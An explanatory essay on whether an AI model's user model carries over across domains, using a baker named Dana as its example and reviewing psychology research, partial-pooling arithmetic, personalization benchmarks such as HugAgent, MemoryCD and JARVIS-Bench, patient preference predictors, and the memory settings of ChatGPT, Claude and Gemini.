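Some opinions that went together among politicians didn't go together among voters at all. Candidates who wanted federal aid for education usually favoured involvement abroad, but Converse found that assuming the same of the public was worse than assuming no connection. An assistant could easily make this mistake with Dana, because language models learn from text, and people who write about politics probably hold more connected opinions than people who don't.

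Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, argue that much of the apparent incoherence comes from relying on single survey questions, which are noisy. When they averaged answers to many questions on one broad area, such as government involvement in the economy, people's preferences were stable and well structured. This is a good reason for an assistant to combine many remarks before deciding what someone believes. But they averaged only within an area, so the result doesn't show that Dana's views on the economy would predict her views on moral issues.

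An overall political label does not solve the problem either. *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (Broockman, 2015) shows that a citizen's ideology score measures how often their views fall on the liberal or conservative side, not what they want on each issue. Someone with a middling score may hold strong liberal views on some issues and strong conservative views on others. For the ballot measure, the assistant would probably learn more from a few questions about its subject than from a label.

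### When a good rule stops working

If Dana applied her bakery rules consistently to everything, she would be easy to predict. But the rules might still work badly for her, because how well a heuristic works depends on the situation as well as on the person using it.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that how well a rule of thumb works depends on how well it fits its environment. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two cities can guess that it is the larger one, and will often be right because people talk more about large cities. The same rule is a poor way to decide which of two diseases to worry about, since the more famous disease may be rarer.

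Kahneman is known for studying errors of intuition, and Klein studied the skill of firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. The environment must contain reliable cues to what is happening or will happen next, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

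One of their examples is nurses who could spot life-threatening infections in newborn babies before blood tests came back positive. A few of the signs these nurses relied on were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse with excellent judgement about adults could misread some babies by applying that same judgement to them.

Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are expert at some parts of their work but not others. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at detecting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he infected them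 himself.

The table applies the two conditions to Dana's decisions.

| Decision | Are there reliable cues? | Has Dana learned them? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to sell a new loaf | Yes, such as Saturday's sales | Yes, through frequent practice |
| How to save for a pension | Very few for share prices, good ones for average life expectancy | No |
| Whether to have a growth removed | Often, such as scans and clinical trials | No, but her doctor may have |
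| How to vote on the ballot measure | Few for its long-term effects | No |

The first condition is also a reason to treat her scorn for professional forecasts differently in each domain. Kahneman and Klein say that the future prices of individual shares and long-term political events are nearly unpredictable, but that medicine is fairly predictable.

An assistant also can't use Dana's confidence to decide which rules to carry over. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy, partly because people don't know where their intuitions come from. Even if Dana feels as sure about her operation as she does about her bread, the assistant should check what she has had a chance to learn, because reproducing her excellent bakery judgement exactly could still give her bad medical advice.

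### Calculating a first guess

If an assistant does predict Dana's attitude in a new domain, it can use the correlation to judge how far to trust what it already knows. Kahneman and Klein illustrate the usual mistake with Julie, a student who could read fluently at four. Most people asked to guess her university grades choose an average as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is only weakly related to university grades, so the best guess is much closer to an ordinary student's average.

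Suppose a test of how strongly people prefer trials to commitments puts Dana two standard deviations above average at work. A standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically differ, and two above average means that she scores higher than about 98% of people. Suppose also that this trait has a correlation of 0.3 between work and health. If the scores in both domains follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the best guess for health is the correlation times the known score:

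*0.3 × 2 = 0.6*

This would place her above about 73% of people. The uncertainty that remains, also in standard deviations, is:

*√(1 − 0.3²) = √0.91 ≈ 0.95*

An assistant that knew nothing about Dana would have an uncertainty of 1, so a year of bakery conversations has reduced it by only about 5%. There is still about a one in four chance that her judgement about health is below average.

The assistant can improve this guess as it learns about Dana's health decisions, such as how she chose between two treatments. *Partial pooling* combines the earlier guess with the new evidence and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Each one's weight is 1 divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation.

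1. **Weigh the first guess.** Its variance is 0.91, so its weight is 1 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.1.
2. **Weigh the new evidence.** Suppose the assistant sees four health decisions with an average score of −0.5, slightly below the average person's. Each is a noisy sign of her attitude, with a variance of 1. Averaging four of them cuts the variance to 0.25, so their weight is 4.
3. **Combine them.** The new estimate is the weighted average:

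*(1.1 × 0.6 + 4 × −0.5) ÷ (1.1 + 4) ≈ −0.26*

The best guess has moved from above average to below average, and the uncertainty has fallen from 0.95 to 0.44. The four health decisions supply 78% of the weight. An assistant that started from the average person instead of Dana's work would have estimated −0.4, so the bakery history now changes the estimate by only 0.14 of a standard deviation.

The result depends heavily on the correlation, as the next table shows for the same score at work and the same four decisions.

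| Correlation between work and health | First guess | Remaining uncertainty | Estimate after four health decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (investing and health risks in Weber and colleagues' later study) | 0.08 | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| 0.30 (the example above) | 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| 0.46 (financial and health risks in their first study) | 0.92 | 0.89 | −0.16 |
| 0.80 (an invented, very consistent trait) | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

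Dana's behaviour at work still outweighs four pieces of direct evidence only in the last row. Weber and colleagues report no correlation as high as 0.8 between different domains of risk-taking.

The real problem is harder than these calculations. Nobody has published a correlation for Dana's exact trait, so a designer would have to estimate it from similar people or use one for a related trait. The four decisions also have to be separate pieces of evidence, because four remarks about the same operation, made on the same anxious evening, are closer to one observation than to four.

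### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

This reasoning is especially hard to apply to someone who can't be asked. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman who suffered severe brain damage when her heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

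Relatives who decide for a patient usually have to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as *substituted judgement*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review that found they were wrong in about a third of cases. Earp and colleagues put relatives' accuracy only slightly above chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best.

An older proposal was to survey the public and predict a patient's wishes from those of people of a similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that this relies on facts about a group instead of the patient's own values. Earp and colleagues propose training a language model on material from the patient, such as emails, social media posts and health records, and any answers they had given to questions about treatment. The model would predict what the patient would choose, how they would want the decision made and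 how certain they would be.

Predicting treatment wishes in this way would be an extreme case of transfer if most of the material had nothing to do with medicine. To support the idea, Earp and colleagues point out that language models have predicted people's film ratings and survey answers, and have imitated a philosopher's replies to new questions. They acknowledge that going from film ratings to life-or-death decisions is "no small leap", and they knew of no attempt to do it apart from their own informal experiments.

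By the earlier arithmetic, if a treatment choice split people evenly, a trait that had a 0.3 correlation with the choice would predict it correctly about 60% of the time. To be right two thirds of the time, roughly the accuracy the systematic review suggests for relatives, the trait would need a correlation of 0.5. A model that combined many traits might do better than any one of them, but that would need testing.

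The proposal does allow more relevant evidence to count for more. Earp and colleagues suggest passing the medical material through training more often than, say, a record of purchases. This resembles partial pooling, except that the designer picks the weights. They recommend checking how such adjustments affect accuracy, which matters here because a patient may have written thousands of emails but answered only four questions about treatment. They also suggest starting from a model trained on population data, which would give the predictor a basis for its predictions when a patient has left little evidence.

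Some critics object that a machine cannot appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that this would hold the predictor to a higher standard than relatives. If S had told her husband that she wouldn't want tube feeding, people would accept his report even if he didn't understand her reasons. The reply is good when someone reports a wish about the treatment in question, but weaker when a model infers the wish from emails about something else. Whether an attitude in those emails extends to the treatment depends on the reasons behind it, as it did with Dana's rule and the growth.

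Patients may also care about how others work out their wishes. S might not want anyone to infer hers from her social media posts, even correctly. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the predictor or exclude particular sources, and the same choice would make sense for an ordinary assistant's user model. This doesn't help S, who never had the chance to choose, and Earp and colleagues leave open whether a hospital should use the predictor without prior consent.

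Another objection is that nobody can check the prediction, since S can't say whether it is right. The nearest substitute is to ask healthy people about imagined situations, but they might choose differently in real ones. Earp and colleagues answer that the same uncertainty affects relatives and written instructions. This is true, so researchers could compare the predictor with relatives on the same imagined cases before any hospital relies on it.

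Earp and colleagues accept that language models can write confidently even when their evidence is poor, and that this needs fixing before doctors use such a system. One remedy they suggest is to report how uncertain each prediction is. A predictor trained only on Dana's messages about bread should report almost as much uncertainty for Dana as for a stranger.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* has since proposed a different AI-based predictor, while Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) still defend the personalized approach in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

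Unlike S, Dana can still answer questions, so her assistant could ask her now what she would want in a few medical situations and record her answers and reasons. By the earlier calculation, four such answers could outweigh everything it has learned from the bakery.

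## Testing whether a user model helps outside the domain it came from

If Dana answers some questions about medical treatment, the designer of her assistant can also use her answers to test it. The designer would hide the answers, give the assistant only its notes from the bakery, and count how many answers it predicts correctly. Psychology can suggest how closely people's choices in different domains are related, but only a test like this can show how much of that relationship an assistant picks up. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how such systems store information, lists as an open question which memories generalize and which are "hopelessly context-specific".

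### What to compare

A designer can learn very little from a single score. If the assistant correctly predicts 60% of Dana's answers, the score may reflect what it has learned about her, or most people may answer the same way. To find out which, the designer needs to ask the assistant the same questions several times and change only what it has read beforehand.

| What the assistant reads before predicting Dana's medical answers | What the score shows |
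|---|---|
| Nothing personal | How far the model gets by knowing what people usually say |
| Dana's answers to other medical questions | How much personal information helps when it is about the right subject |
| Dana's bakery notes | How much the user model helps in a new domain |
| A stranger's notes | Whether the help comes from knowing Dana or from having any notes at all |

The questions must be the same each time, because some domains are easier to predict than others. The notes should be similar in length. Ideally, the designer uses two sets of notes from the stranger, one about medicine and one about work. If the stranger's work notes help as much as Dana's, the assistant has learned nothing about Dana from her notes.

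Dana should also answer the questions again a week or two later, because people don't always give the same answers twice. If she changes 15% of her answers, it would be unreasonable to expect an assistant to get much more than 85% right.

A simple formula then gives the share of the benefit that the assistant keeps when it changes domain:

*Share kept = (other-domain score − no-context score) ÷ (same-domain score − no-context score)*

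Suppose the assistant correctly predicts 50% of Dana's medical answers with no notes, 70% with her other medical answers and 54% with her bakery notes. The other medical answers added 20 points and the bakery notes added 4, so the share kept is 4/20, or 20%. The share would be 100% if the bakery notes helped as much as the other medical answers, and negative if they made the predictions worse.

The formula is sensitive to small errors when the same-domain notes add little. If they add only one point, an error of half a point changes the share by 50 percentage points. The average can also hide large differences between people. A share of 20% could mean that the notes help everyone a little, or that they help some people a lot and harm others. Designers should therefore publish the original scores as well as the share, and check the results for each person.

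### Policy beliefs: HugAgent

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) came closest to this design. The researchers collected people's views on healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules about what can be built where). More than 120 people took part, and the researchers kept the 54 who passed their quality checks. Each person filled in a questionnaire and then talked to a chatbot, which asked follow-up questions about their reasons. Each interview produced 8 to 20 questions and answers.

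Language models then tried to predict each person's current beliefs, such as whether more accurate technology would make them more or less favourable to cameras, and how their views would change in response to new information. For example, the questionnaire asked how people would feel about cameras if the footage were kept for only two days and checked only after a problem. People gave their new level of support from 1 to 10 and rated from 1 to 5 how much various reasons mattered. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on the 10-point scale or one point on the 5-point scale.

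To measure how consistent people were, the researchers repeated the exercise after 14 days. The 13 people in the final retest sample matched their own earlier answers 84.8% of the time on beliefs and 85.7% on belief changes. With so few people, the true limit could be several points higher or lower.

Li and colleagues ran the domain swap on only two models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B. The "no personal context" row still includes basic facts such as age and education, and the stranger's interview was about the same topic as the questions.

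| What the model read | GPT-4o, beliefs | GPT-4o, belief changes | Qwen2.5-32B, beliefs | Qwen2.5-32B, belief changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal context | 58.49% | 39.83% | 50.92% | 32.12% |
| Same person, same domain | 74.66% | 63.11% | 77.17% | 58.96% |
| Same person, other domain | 58.56% | 44.64% | 55.76% | 33.13% |
| Stranger, same domain | 54.45% | 39.30% | 60.44% | 38.16% |
| Share of benefit kept | Under 1% | 21% | 18% | 4% |

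For GPT-4o's predictions of beliefs, the calculation is:

*(58.56 − 58.49) ÷ (74.66 − 58.49) = 0.07 ÷ 16.17 ≈ 0.4%*

For belief changes it is:

*(44.64 − 39.83) ÷ (63.11 − 39.83) = 4.81 ÷ 23.28 ≈ 21%*

Most of the benefit disappeared in both models. The way people change their minds did not consistently carry over better than what they believe, since Qwen2.5-32B shows the opposite pattern. Both models are now old. Several newer ones have been run on the main test, but nobody has published their results on the swap.

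Much of the 21% benefit may have come from correcting a bad starting point. The scoring of belief changes is so lenient that random guessing gets 43.1%, which is better than GPT-4o did with no context and almost as good as it did with an interview from another domain. A baseline that always gave the majority answer scored 65.8% on beliefs and 58.2% on belief changes, well above GPT-4o's scores with those interviews. Any test of transfer should include a simple baseline like this, because a designer who had survey data could use it instead of a user model.

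The figure of under 1% is also very uncertain. With only 356 questions about beliefs, chance alone could easily move a score by two or three points. If the true difference had been 3 points instead of 0.07, the share kept would have been 19%. Measuring this share to within 10 percentage points would take about 7,000 questions if errors in the two conditions were unrelated, and fewer if the model tended to get the same questions right in both.

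GPT-4o gained nothing from reading a stranger's interview on the topic being tested, so its improvement with the right person's interview came from knowing about that person. But Qwen2.5-32B did better with a stranger's interview on the topic being tested than with the person's own interview on a different topic. Li and colleagues conclude that the models were matching material on the topic instead of forming a consistent picture of the person.

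That conclusion is plausible, but the results may instead reflect a weak connection between people's opinions across these domains, as Converse found with foreign and domestic policy. In that case, even a perfect reader of people's healthcare interviews would learn little about their views on zoning. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking how well people's answers in one domain predict their answers in another. If the answers were closely related and the model still failed, the problem would be in the model.

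### Missing a change of mind

Models had trouble with belief changes even when they had an interview on the right topic. Li and colleagues split the task into predicting whether a belief would change and predicting the direction of the change. On healthcare, GPT-4o got the direction right 89% of the time, but it was right about whether a belief changed only 49% of the time, compared with 80% for people retaking the test. Qwen2.5-32B scored 84% on direction and 33% on whether a belief changed. When the models were wrong, they had usually predicted that a person's view would stay the same.

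Longer interviews didn't help. Across the three domains, average accuracy on belief changes stayed within one point of its level after five questions and answers. Interview length made no difference for 43% of the combinations of person and domain.

The model's accuracy depended on whether its input included the few answers that revealed the person's main reasons. In a test on surveillance, the researchers kept the first seven answers and replaced the rest with unrelated talk about the weather. The model did as well as it had with the full interview, and sometimes slightly better. When the researchers removed those seven answers and kept the rest, accuracy fell sharply. On surveillance and healthcare, adding more of the interview also made the model more confident in its wrong predictions.

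Suppose Dana has often told her assistant that she would rather wait than commit, and her doctor then tells her that a growth is likely to spread. The assistant may predict that she will still prefer to wait. A year of consistent notes could make it more confident in that prediction without making the prediction more likely to be right.

### Shopping tastes: MemoryCD

The results for shopping are more encouraging. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used real Amazon reviews by 323 people who had reviewed books, electronics, personal-care products, and home and kitchen items. Models read a person's reviews from the first three categories and predicted how many stars the person would give particular home and kitchen products. They also ranked products by how much the person was likely to want them, and wrote reviews and review titles in the person's style.

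Without the user's history, GPT-5's predicted ratings were off by 0.43 stars on average. With the user's electronics reviews, that error fell to 0.30, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from about 0.9 to 0.55. Book reviews helped much less, and many scores stayed close to those with no history.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the products have in common. People judge both electronics and kitchen equipment by brand, durability and how well they work. Someone who complains about flimsy plastic on headphones may well complain about it on a blender, but their opinion of a novel wouldn't help predict that.

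A simpler possible explanation is that the electronics reviews only showed how generous the person was with stars, or that Amazon ratings tend to be high. Book reviews would show both too, so their weak results count against this explanation, but they don't rule it out because people may judge novels by a different standard. Adding a stranger's electronics reviews and the person's own average rating to the comparison would help settle this.

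MemoryCD also lacks the same-domain score that the formula needs, because the 323 people were not tested with their own home and kitchen history. A different group of 110 heavy reviewers was, and GPT-5's error for them was 0.26 stars. Using that figure gives:

*(0.43 − 0.30) ÷ (0.43 − 0.26) ≈ 76%*

About three quarters of the benefit seems to have carried over from electronics, but this is a rough guess because one group may have been easier to predict than the other.

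The researchers then gave models the reviews from all three other categories and compared six ways of handling that much text. The table shows the results for GPT-5. The ranking score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right products are in the top three places.

| Method | What it does with the history | Rating error (lower is better) | Ranking score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | Puts all of it in the prompt | 0.354 | 0.299 |
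| Mem0 | Extracts important facts and preferences | 0.367 | 0.284 |
| LoCoMo | Searches for relevant passages | 0.348 | 0.355 |
| ReadAgent | Shortens passages and looks up the originals when needed | 0.408 | 0.304 |
| MemoryBank | Keeps updating a profile of the person | 0.326 | 0.319 |
| A-Mem | Writes notes and links them to one another | 0.316 | 0.239 |

A-Mem gave the most accurate ratings but the worst rankings, so a designer who tested only one task could easily choose the wrong method for another. MemoryBank was better than the plain long context on both measures, though not the best on either.

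GPT-5 also predicted ratings with an error of 0.30 from the electronics reviews alone, lower than any of the six methods achieved with all three categories. The difference from A-Mem is small, but it suggests that choosing the right source domain can matter as much as how the software processes the history. GPT-5 did best at ranking when it had all three categories.

Rankings seem to carry over much less well than ratings. In the separate group of home and kitchen reviewers, GPT-5 with LoCoMo scored 0.889 when it could search their history in that category, compared with 0.355 here. Differences between the groups probably can't explain such a large gap. Someone's electronics reviews may show how harshly they would rate a blender but not whether they want one.

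### Daily life: JARVIS-Bench

*Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JARVIS-Bench, a test that covers much more of daily life than shopping. Seventy people used a phone app to record activities such as meals, work, sleep, travel, exercise and entertainment. They also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, divided into seven groups on single areas of life and an eighth that combined several areas. The researchers kept the 42 people who supplied enough data and confirmed that the finished record resembled their life. Each record covered 28 to 44 days.

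The researchers then tested 54 models, giving them more and more information about each person. GPT-6 Astra did best with the most information.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 35.0% |
| The first 14 days of the record | 51.2% |
| The whole record | 55.0% |
| The whole record and a profile of the person | 58.9% |
| All of the above and a summary drawn from the survey answers | 73.2% |

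Random guessing would score 25%. Most of the record's benefit came from the first two weeks, and the remaining two to four weeks added less than 4 points. A new assistant may therefore not need a long history to become useful.

The model reached the top score of 73.2% by reading a summary based on the same survey answers it was trying to predict. The summary was deliberately vague and didn't mention any question or option, but an ordinary assistant wouldn't have it. A realistic score for an assistant that only observes what someone does is 55%. On the other hand, the researchers counted each person's own answers as 100% and didn't repeat the questions to check their consistency. If these participants were about as consistent as those in HugAgent, the highest score to expect would be nearer 85%.

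A more serious problem is that a language model invented about half of the events in each record. It wrote them to fill gaps, using a summary of the person's survey answers and a plan for which events should hint at which preferences. The researchers argue that these events strengthen a signal that was already there, but their own check gives reason to doubt this. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34.7% with no information, 38.1% with only the real events and 49.1% with the full record, so 11 of the 14 points it gained from the record depended on invented events. For Qwen3.6-27B, about 10 of 13 points did.

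JARVIS-Bench includes two tests described as measures of cross-domain transfer, run mainly on three sizes of GPT-5. The drop-one test removes all events from one domain. The keep-one test starts with no events and adds those from only one domain. The largest effects were for leisure, where removing leisure events lowered scores on leisure questions by an average of 12.8 points and adding only leisure events raised them by 20.8.

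Both figures are scores on leisure questions, so they show how much those questions depend on leisure evidence. They don't establish Zhang and colleagues' claim that leisure is the dominant source of transfer. To measure transfer from leisure, the researchers would have to keep only the leisure events and report the scores on questions about food, work or travel. The appendix gives results for each model, but again only on questions from the domain that was removed or kept. Since the models answer all 100 questions in the test, the researchers may already have the data for this comparison.

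The drop-one results slightly suggest transfer. Removing records of sleeping and waking lowered scores on questions about daily routine by only 0.7 points, and removing social and exercise events lowered scores on questions about social life and wellbeing by 2.5 points. The researchers think that other events supply the same information. For example, a late dinner suggests a late bedtime. That is reasonable, but the language model that wrote the invented events may have added the clue about bedtime to the dinner. Repeating the test with only the real events would show whether the information was there before the model added its own.

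The questions that combined several areas of life were the hardest. Even with the summary of the survey answers, the best model got only 67.1% of them right.

### Digital twins built from surveys

Another group of researchers builds *digital twins*, which in this field are language models given a person's answers to earlier questions and used to predict how that person would answer new ones. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 500 questions from 2,058 people in the United States. The questions covered personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and other subjects, and took each person nearly two and a half hours to answer. The researchers set aside 88 questions from 17 tasks to test the twins. Most of the tasks were experiments on common errors of judgement, such as continuing with something because one has already paid for it. The rest asked whether people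 would buy various products at a given price.

People who repeated the 88 questions at least two weeks later matched their earlier answers 81.7% of the time. The best twins scored 71.7%, or about 88% of the human figure. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a user model works on new kinds of questions, mainly because nobody had compared the twins with a model that knew nothing about the person. *Beyond Recall* (2026) also objects that the twins were only filling gaps within a single survey. The objection is partly fair, though an experiment about wasted money is quite different from a personality questionnaire.

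Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on subjects including politics, privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. Across 164 outcomes, they compared full twins with models that had less information.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
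| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Nothing, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy measure makes the twins look better than they are because it gives partial credit for close answers. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.83. A model can therefore score well by giving everyone a typical answer. Twins given hundreds of a person's answers scored 0.002 higher than twins given 14 demographic facts, a difference that was not statistically significant.

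The correlation is more informative because it shows whether a twin's answers distinguish one person from another. The personal answers did make a difference here, but a correlation of 0.197 is still weak. By the arithmetic used earlier for Dana's attitude to health, it would reduce the uncertainty about a person's answer by only about 2%. The study had no same-domain condition, so it can't show what share of the benefit carried over to new subjects, but the benefit there was small.

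A more recent paper, *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), tries to make better use of the same survey answers. It starts from the view that knowing more about a person doesn't by itself produce a faithful twin. The system first works out what the answer to a new question might depend on, then searches the person's earlier answers for evidence about those things. For Dana's operation, it would look for how she deals with irreversible choices rather than for mentions of surgery.

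*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) divides a person's survey answers into their background, how they approach choices, and what they value. This resembles the division between facts, heuristics and tastes, and lets researchers check which part helps a prediction. Both projects use questions from Twin-2K-500. Even very good results on those questions would not show whether a twin could predict what someone does about a pension or an illness.

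### Why shopping and policy give different answers

Transfer is better explained by whether a person has the same reasons in both domains than by whether the model covers tastes or beliefs. Books are a matter of taste, yet people's reviews of them revealed little about their preferences in kitchen equipment. Durability matters for both a radio and a kettle, but a question about whether more accurate technology would make someone favour surveillance cameras has no obvious equivalent in an interview about zoning.

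MemoryCD's cross-domain test also provided more evidence about each person, with almost a thousand past reviews on average, compared with at most about 20 answers in HugAgent's interviews. Combining many small clues can reveal a tendency that no single clue shows clearly, as Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder found with survey questions. HugAgent's tests of interview length don't settle whether combining more answers would help with transfer, because those tests used interviews from the same domain as the questions.

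The studies also differ in what they predict. A star rating combines an opinion of a product with a habit of being generous or harsh, and that habit may apply to everything a person buys. HugAgent asked how particular considerations affect people's opinions of particular policies, so general habits can help less in predicting the answers.

Some of the difference may be due to the models. MemoryCD's best results came from GPT-5, and nobody has run HugAgent's domain swap on it. Training might also help. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) trained a model to adjust to a person from a few examples and tested it in unfamiliar domains. On a benchmark called HiCUPID, this cut the loss in performance from changing domain by 48%, to about 6 points. In one example, the model suggested a walk through a historic neighbourhood, a history book and the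 user's favourite bubble tea. Reusing known tastes this way is sensible, but it is much easier than working out whether a rule of judgement still makes sense in a new domain.

A designer should therefore expect a different share to carry over for each pair of domains and each kind of stored item. If Dana opened a café next to the bakery, her assistant could probably reuse much of what it knows about how she chooses equipment and tests new products. The move from bread to surgery looks more like the move from healthcare to zoning, and her notes may help little with it.

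### What nobody has tested yet

No published study includes all the conditions in the first table, retests the same people, and uses current models. HugAgent has the best design but used old models for the swap. MemoryCD has far more evidence about each person but does not include a stranger's history. JARVIS-Bench uses good models and covers several areas of life but has not reported the most important comparison.

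The tests also reveal little about heuristics. Researchers have measured whether models can predict ratings, opinions and survey answers, and a heuristic such as Dana's preference for cheap trials might affect any of these. But none of the studies identifies a rule that someone uses in one domain and then checks whether they also use it in another. Such a test would need cases where the rule fits, like the hay fever tablets, and cases where it doesn't, like the growth. An assistant that always applied the rule would do well on the first kind of case and badly on the second, and an average score could hide the difference.

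The tests also don't involve serious decisions. People rated products they had bought, gave opinions on policy or answered questions about imagined situations. Some evidence suggests that harder cases would turn out worse. *Beyond Recall* notes that the original twins reproduced the overall results of only 6 out of 10 behavioural experiments, and that they made systematic errors on medical decisions and political attitudes, two of the four areas where Dana wants help.

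Another gap is the source of the user model. In surveys and research interviews, people all answer the same well-chosen questions, while an assistant has only what its user happens to mention. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) makes a similar point about businesses, whose existing customer records are mixed and were not designed for building twins. A test for assistants should start from notes an assistant actually wrote over several months, including any that are vague or wrong.

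All of these studies measure only how well a model predicts people. To test how well it helps them, a researcher could give Dana two answers to a medical question, one written with her bakery notes and one without, and ask which she found more useful. A doctor could check both for missing or misleading information.

Finally, an assistant usually has some information from the new domain as well as notes from another one. Dana will mention her symptoms, her worries and what her doctor said as soon as she asks for help. Designers need to know whether the bakery notes still add anything after she has answered one, two or four medical questions. The partial pooling example suggests that their value would fall quickly. Designers could check this with volunteers by adding medical answers one at a time, comparing the scores with and without the older notes after each answer, and finding the point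 at which the two scores become the same.

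## Setting the boundary between carrying over and starting afresh

The companies that sell assistants had to choose a default before anyone had measured transfer well. In late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all carry what they know about a user into new conversations when their memory features are on, and a user who wants a reset has to ask for it. The boundaries they offer mostly apply to a project or a single chat. None of the three companies describes a setting that would keep Dana's business habits out of medical answers wherever she asks. She could write an instruction to do this, but in the forum thread *Restore "Reference Chat History" Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, a ChatGPT user who suggests a similar instruction warns that it is "not a perfect technical guarantee".

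### Accounts, projects and agents

By default, ChatGPT can draw on a user's whole account. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* listed past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources for an answer. The main exception is a *project*, a folder of related chats and files, for which some users can choose "project-only memory" when they create it. According to the August 2025 announcement, quoted in Willison's *ChatGPT release notes*, chats in such a project don't use saved memories from outside it, and later chats outside don't use anything from the project.

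Anthropic launched Claude's memory for workplace customers on 11 September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025). At launch, each project had a separate memory, which Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* presented as a "safety guardrail" that kept sensitive conversations contained. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* still described each project's memory as separate on 31 August 2026.

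By 23 November 2026, Anthropic had rewritten that help page. A project now uses its own memory and what Claude has learned in chats outside projects, but not the memory of other projects. What Claude learns in a project stays with that project, though chats outside projects can also use it. Users who want full separation have to turn off a setting called "Use account memory". A few business customers still have the older version, which keeps projects separate.

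The new arrangement lets information pass indirectly between projects. In an ordinary chat, the assistant could pick up Dana's rule about cheap trials from her bakery project and save it to her account memory, then read it there when working in a health project. Someone who set up projects under the 2025 description might not expect that.

Gemini also starts from the whole account. In March 2026, Google said that its Personal Intelligence feature, which draws on past chats, the user's instructions and connected Google apps, was on by default in each new chat for people who had it, though they had to connect the apps themselves. 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026) reported in June that the voice mode could use the same memories. Gemini's nearest equivalent to a project is a notebook. A June 2026 copy of Google's *Create and use notebooks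 in Gemini Apps* describes a notebook as remembering its own sources, instructions and discussions, but mentions no setting that keeps the rest of the account out.

The companies also differ on whether a chat assistant shares its memory with an *agent*, a program that carries out longer tasks. By August 2026, Claude's chats shared one memory with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. In November, this applied only when Cowork ran on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's computer. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can turn screen captures into memories, which OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes as files on the user's device. By June 2026, a user had asked OpenAI in a *Feature request* to let ChatGPT and Codex share memories and chat history.

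Sharing memories with an agent is riskier because the agent can act on a memory in the wrong context before the user sees it. If Dana asked an agent to arrange her operation, it might choose the latest date the hospital offered because it remembered that she likes to delay commitments.

### Sessions with less memory

All three products let a user limit memory for one conversation, but their settings differ in whether they stop the assistant from using the existing user model, adding to it, or both.

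| Setting | Uses the existing user model? | Adds to the user model? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat (October 2026) | The user decides before it starts | No, unless the user later saves the chat |
| ChatGPT locked chat (October 2026) | Yes | Not while it is locked |
| Claude incognito chat (2025 launch post) | No | No |
| Claude chat with memory off (November 2026) | No | No, but Claude can find the chat when it searches past conversations |
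| Gemini chat with Personal Intelligence off (March 2026) | No | Yes, Gemini can use it to personalize other chats |

Dana may want a boundary so that her bakery habits don't influence the medical advice she gets, and also so that her illness stays out of later conversations about the bakery. Turning off Personal Intelligence achieves only the first. A locked ChatGPT conversation can still use her regular memories, but it keeps her new messages from personalizing other chats, so it achieves only the second.

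Users have to choose a ChatGPT temporary chat or a Claude chat without memory before sending the first message, but a conversation can change domain halfway through. Dana might begin by asking the assistant to rearrange next week's rota because she has a hospital appointment, and ten minutes later ask what the doctor's letter means. Gemini users can switch personalization off during a chat, but Gemini can still read the earlier part of the conversation.

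### Sensitive topics, pausing and deleting

Claude has the clearest rule about particular subjects. As of November 2026, it does not store information about sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics unless the user turns on a setting to include them. It then shows a notice each time it saves such information. It never saves some information, such as criminal history, immigration status and financial account numbers, even on request.

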